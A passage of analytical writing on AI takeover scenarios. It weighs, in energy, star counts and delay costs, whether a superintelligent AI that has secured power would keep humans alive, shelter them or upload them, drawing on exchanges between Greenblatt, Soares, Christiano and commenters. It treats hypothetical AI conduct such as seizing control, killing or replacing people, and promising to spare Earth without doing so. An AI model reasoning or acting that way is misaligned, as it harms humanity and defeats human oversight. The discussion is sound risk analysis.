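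An AI that wants as many galaxies as it can get would also lose far more from delay than from keeping human bodies alive. The reachable region contains something like 2 × 10^21 stars. Feeding 8 billion bodies uses 2 × 10^-15 of one star's output, or about 10^-36 of the total. Waiting one second loses about 10^-17 of the total, which is ten billion billion times as much as keeping everyone's body running for as long as the stars last. Greenblatt would go further and give humanity an entire star after the first few decades, since that too would be negligible next to the loss from delay.

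Uploading everyone might not be much quicker than sheltering them. At the scanning speeds estimated earlier, imaging 8 billion brains in a month would take more than 10^15 microscopes. The AI could preserve the brains chemically and scan them later, but it would still have to reach every person first, which is most of the work of getting people into shelters. Uploading would save the time needed to build and supply the shelters.

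All of this assumes a patient AI. An AI that values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait would lose about 0.8% of the value of everything it wants if it were delayed by a month, nearly 300 million times what a patient AI would lose. It would wait for people to reach a shelter only if it had a strong preference for humans.

### The guess of zero to three orders of magnitude

In a September 2025 exchange with Soares under *The title is reasonable*, Greenblatt guessed that keeping people physically alive might be zero to three orders of magnitude more expensive than uploading them. Soares had said that he counts more outcomes as death than Greenblatt does, including one in which an AI sells digitised copies of people to aliens. Greenblatt replied that the definition made little difference to his estimates. He wrote that once an AI had secured its power, making uploads would be "barely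 cheaper" than physical survival.

The commenter who doubted that the gap could be so small has a point if we count only upkeep. Storing a scan on magnetic tape would take about one watt on average, about a hundredth of what a body uses. Storing one in cold DNA would take so little power that the ratio of the body's use to the scan's has no useful upper limit.

Greenblatt replied that the long-term upkeep of living people was negligible compared with the initial delay, which seemed to him similar for sheltering people and for scanning them. Either way, the AI would also have to avoid killing people during its takeover, and counting that requirement would narrow the gap further.

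The commenter half accepted this and asked how long the delay would be. Building collectors around the Sun from the Earth's material might be much faster than starting with the Moon and Mercury, so leaving the Earth alone could delay the AI a lot. Greenblatt answered that the AI could expand on Earth at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then continue. He expected this to take less than a year, and probably less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact and growing mainly in space would probably delay the AI by less than a year, and at most three. The commenter agreed that this was a small fraction but said it was still a lot of galaxies.

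Greenblatt's figures of a month for shelters and a day for uploads differ by a factor of about 30, or one and a half orders of magnitude. The guessed range of zero to three orders of magnitude also happens to be reasonable for watts. Near the physical limit, 100 watts would run 10^19 operations per second, and 0.1 watts, three orders of magnitude less, would run 10^16. The central estimate for a moderately detailed emulation lies between the two. This agreement is a coincidence, because the guess wasn't based on the power an emulation draws.

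Another commenter pointed out that an AI could make uploads and never run them. Greenblatt agreed that this would be much like death, but he thought it unlikely because running some uploads would take so few resources that an AI with any motive to run them would do so.

### A rule for choosing

Suppose an AI sets aside a fixed budget for its preference about humans and wants as much satisfaction from it as possible. It should compare the value it gets for each unit of cost, and choose the substitute if:

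value of a substitute ÷ cost of a substitute > value of a person ÷ cost of a person

Rearranged, this says that the cost gap has to exceed the ratio of the values:

cost of a person ÷ cost of a substitute > value of a person ÷ value of a substitute

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggests that an AI could satisfy a wish for living humans with something fake that takes fewer resources, just as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet. A toy is sometimes enough, but many people buy a dog even though it easily costs a hundred times as much, because they value the toy less than a hundredth as much as the dog.

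If an AI has 800 gigawatts available and values a moderately detailed emulation a fifth as much as a living person, the gap determines its choice.

- Living people at 100 watts: 8 billion of them, worth 8 billion units.
- Emulations at 10 watts, near the physical limit: 80 billion of them, worth 16 billion units.
- Emulations at 2.4 megawatts, on today's hardware: about 330,000 of them, worth 67,000 units.

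With the better computers, a biological human uses 10 times the resources of an emulated one, but the AI values the biological human only 5 times as much, so it replaces everyone with emulations. With today's computers, the same preferences lead it to keep the biological humans.

Now suppose that the AI wants 8 billion humans and gains nothing from more. It runs on all of the Sun's energy, and it values keeping the humans biological rather than emulated at a trillionth of everything it gets from that energy. Switching to 10-watt emulations would save 720 gigawatts, about 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output. If that energy is about as useful to the AI as the rest, keeping the humans biological is worth roughly 500 times as much as the saving, so the AI does not switch.

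A more efficient emulation would not change the AI's choice. Cutting the power per emulated person from 10 watts to 0.01 would raise the ratio of biological to emulated energy use from 10 to 10,000, but the total saving would grow only from 720 gigawatts to just under 800. The saving from a fixed number of people can't exceed the energy they were using, so the first tenfold reduction captures 90% of the possible saving.

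Delay could reverse the result. If sheltering people took a month and uploading them took a day, uploading would save a patient AI about 3 × 10^-11 of its long-run resources, which would outweigh a preference for bodies worth a trillionth of those resources. If both took about a month, uploading would save almost nothing, and the preference would outweigh the savings.

Under this rule, an AI that cares about living people getting what they want may place no value on uploading someone who objects, in which case no saving in compute or energy is large enough to justify it. An AI that sees no difference between a person and an upload will choose whichever uses fewer resources, however small the saving. An AI that values an improved version of humanity a hundred times as much as the existing one will make the replacement even if it takes fifty times the resources.

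### What a billionth and a trillionth would buy

In 2023 Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. He expected that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. At Greenblatt's rate, a month's delay would lose the AI a fraction of its resources in the middle of that range.

In the same debate, Soares considered adding a footnote to his warnings to say that an AI might store people's brain states and run them again later. Christiano replied that this caveat was important for an AI that would spend a trillionth of its resources on kindness, but that at a billionth he didn't "even think the humans have to die."

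The table of delays shows why the line might fall there. An AI willing to give up a trillionth could delay for a day, which is hardly enough time to build shelters for 8 billion people but might be enough to preserve their brains if the machines were ready. Giving up a billionth would allow a delay of three years, long enough to save their bodies and probably their planet. For an AI that wanted people to get what they want, the fact that uploads need fewer resources would therefore matter only if it were willing to give up between about a trillionth and a few hundred-billionths, since less would not be enough even for uploads and more would be enough to keep people alive.

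This leaves out an AI that doesn't mind which form humans take. It would have many times the resources needed for shelters and would still upload everyone to save a day. Christiano's threshold assumes that the AI cares about the people themselves, which is the main thing Soares disputes.

### Whether a slight preference earns a slight share

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that an AI would spare 800 gigawatts for human bodies only if it preferred the result to everything else it could do with that power. They point out that almost nobody keeps a pile of forty-one stones at home, though it would take very little money or effort. Similarly, few people spare the sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed.

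Yudkowsky also argues that if Arnault spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. The argument still holds if each of an AI's projects uses only as much power as all human bodies, rather than all the sunlight reaching Earth. The Sun's output could then run about 500 trillion different projects, or about ten times as many if 10-watt emulations replaced the bodies, but most conceivable projects would still get no power.

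These are good arguments against expecting an AI to keep humans alive by accident. Yudkowsky acknowledges that they don't show what an AI with a preference about humans would do. By analogy, Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one.

Greenblatt objects to the stones for another reason. Under *The title is reasonable*, he calculates that asking an AI to spare humanity would be like asking someone with a million dollars for a tenth of a cent or less. He thinks most American households would want to be paid more than that to keep a pile of stones. Humans would also be much more salient to an AI than stones are to a household. Soares answered that he had never claimed humans would use up a large fraction of the universe. He argued that an AI without a motive to spare people will not accept even a tiny loss for them, and that nobody knows how to build that motive in. The two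 therefore hardly disagree about the size of the loss.

The most useful objection to Greenblatt came from a commenter who argues that an AI that cares slightly about something won't necessarily give it a small share of its resources. Suppose preserving the Earth requires a billionth of the reachable universe, and that this is one galaxy. A galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, and an AI that cares only slightly about the Earth would rather have the stars. The commenter compares the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper doesn't fill 1% of the pantry with apples, but buys only peaches unless they particularly want variety.

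If an AI values each extra unit of any good as much as the last, it will put all its resources into whichever option gives the most value per unit of resources. It would give humans a small share only if its other aims had diminishing returns or its preferences worked differently.

The same commenter adds that an AI might say it would keep the Earth when someone asks it quickly, but never do it. Turning a galaxy into something takes many steps, and at each one the AI could switch to an option it likes better. If it had a 90% chance of sticking with the Earth at each step, it would have about a 35% chance of doing so through ten steps and about a 0.003% chance through a hundred.

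Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He used "slight caring" to mean a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources for something, even after learning that one is enormously rich. He would call the attitude to apples a slight preference, and he agreed that the value of a galaxy could outweigh it. He cited people as evidence that slight caring exists. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or wipe out aliens for their planet when they would give up so little by leaving them alone.

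The commenter accepted that people often behave this way, but thought it a poor description of a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards an AI for good results. Another commenter thought human kindness of this sort comes from a failure to grasp large numbers. A superintelligence would be unlikely to share that failure, the commenter argued, because it would damage its other abilities. Greenblatt thinks it is far from obvious that advanced minds would care only about how matter ends up arranged across the universe.

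The objection is right that the word "slight" cannot settle the matter. An AI might prefer a world with humans to one without them and still refuse to give up a single star for them. But Greenblatt's kind of caring doesn't require confusion about the numbers. Someone who keeps a promise instead of taking a bribe may understand exactly how much money they are turning down. Estimates of power or delay cannot tell us whether training gives an AI similar motives.

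Greenblatt lists three ways a small motive could fail even if the AI had the right kind. The AI might be impatient. Several AIs might be racing for resources, so that any AI that paused for humans would lose a substantial part of its share. Or the AI might never act on the motive, much as human organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. He originally put the chance that small motives exist at around 85%, and the chance that they fail for one of these reasons at around 20%.

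One of those motives is the compensation that Greenblatt thinks distant civilisations might give an AI for keeping humans alive. He considers this more likely to save people than the AI's own kindness. After the discussion, he put the chance at about 35% that an AI would care enough by itself to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on human survival. At his rate of loss, a ten-billionth covers three to four months of delay, which would be enough for shelters by his estimate, but perhaps not enough for the Earth.
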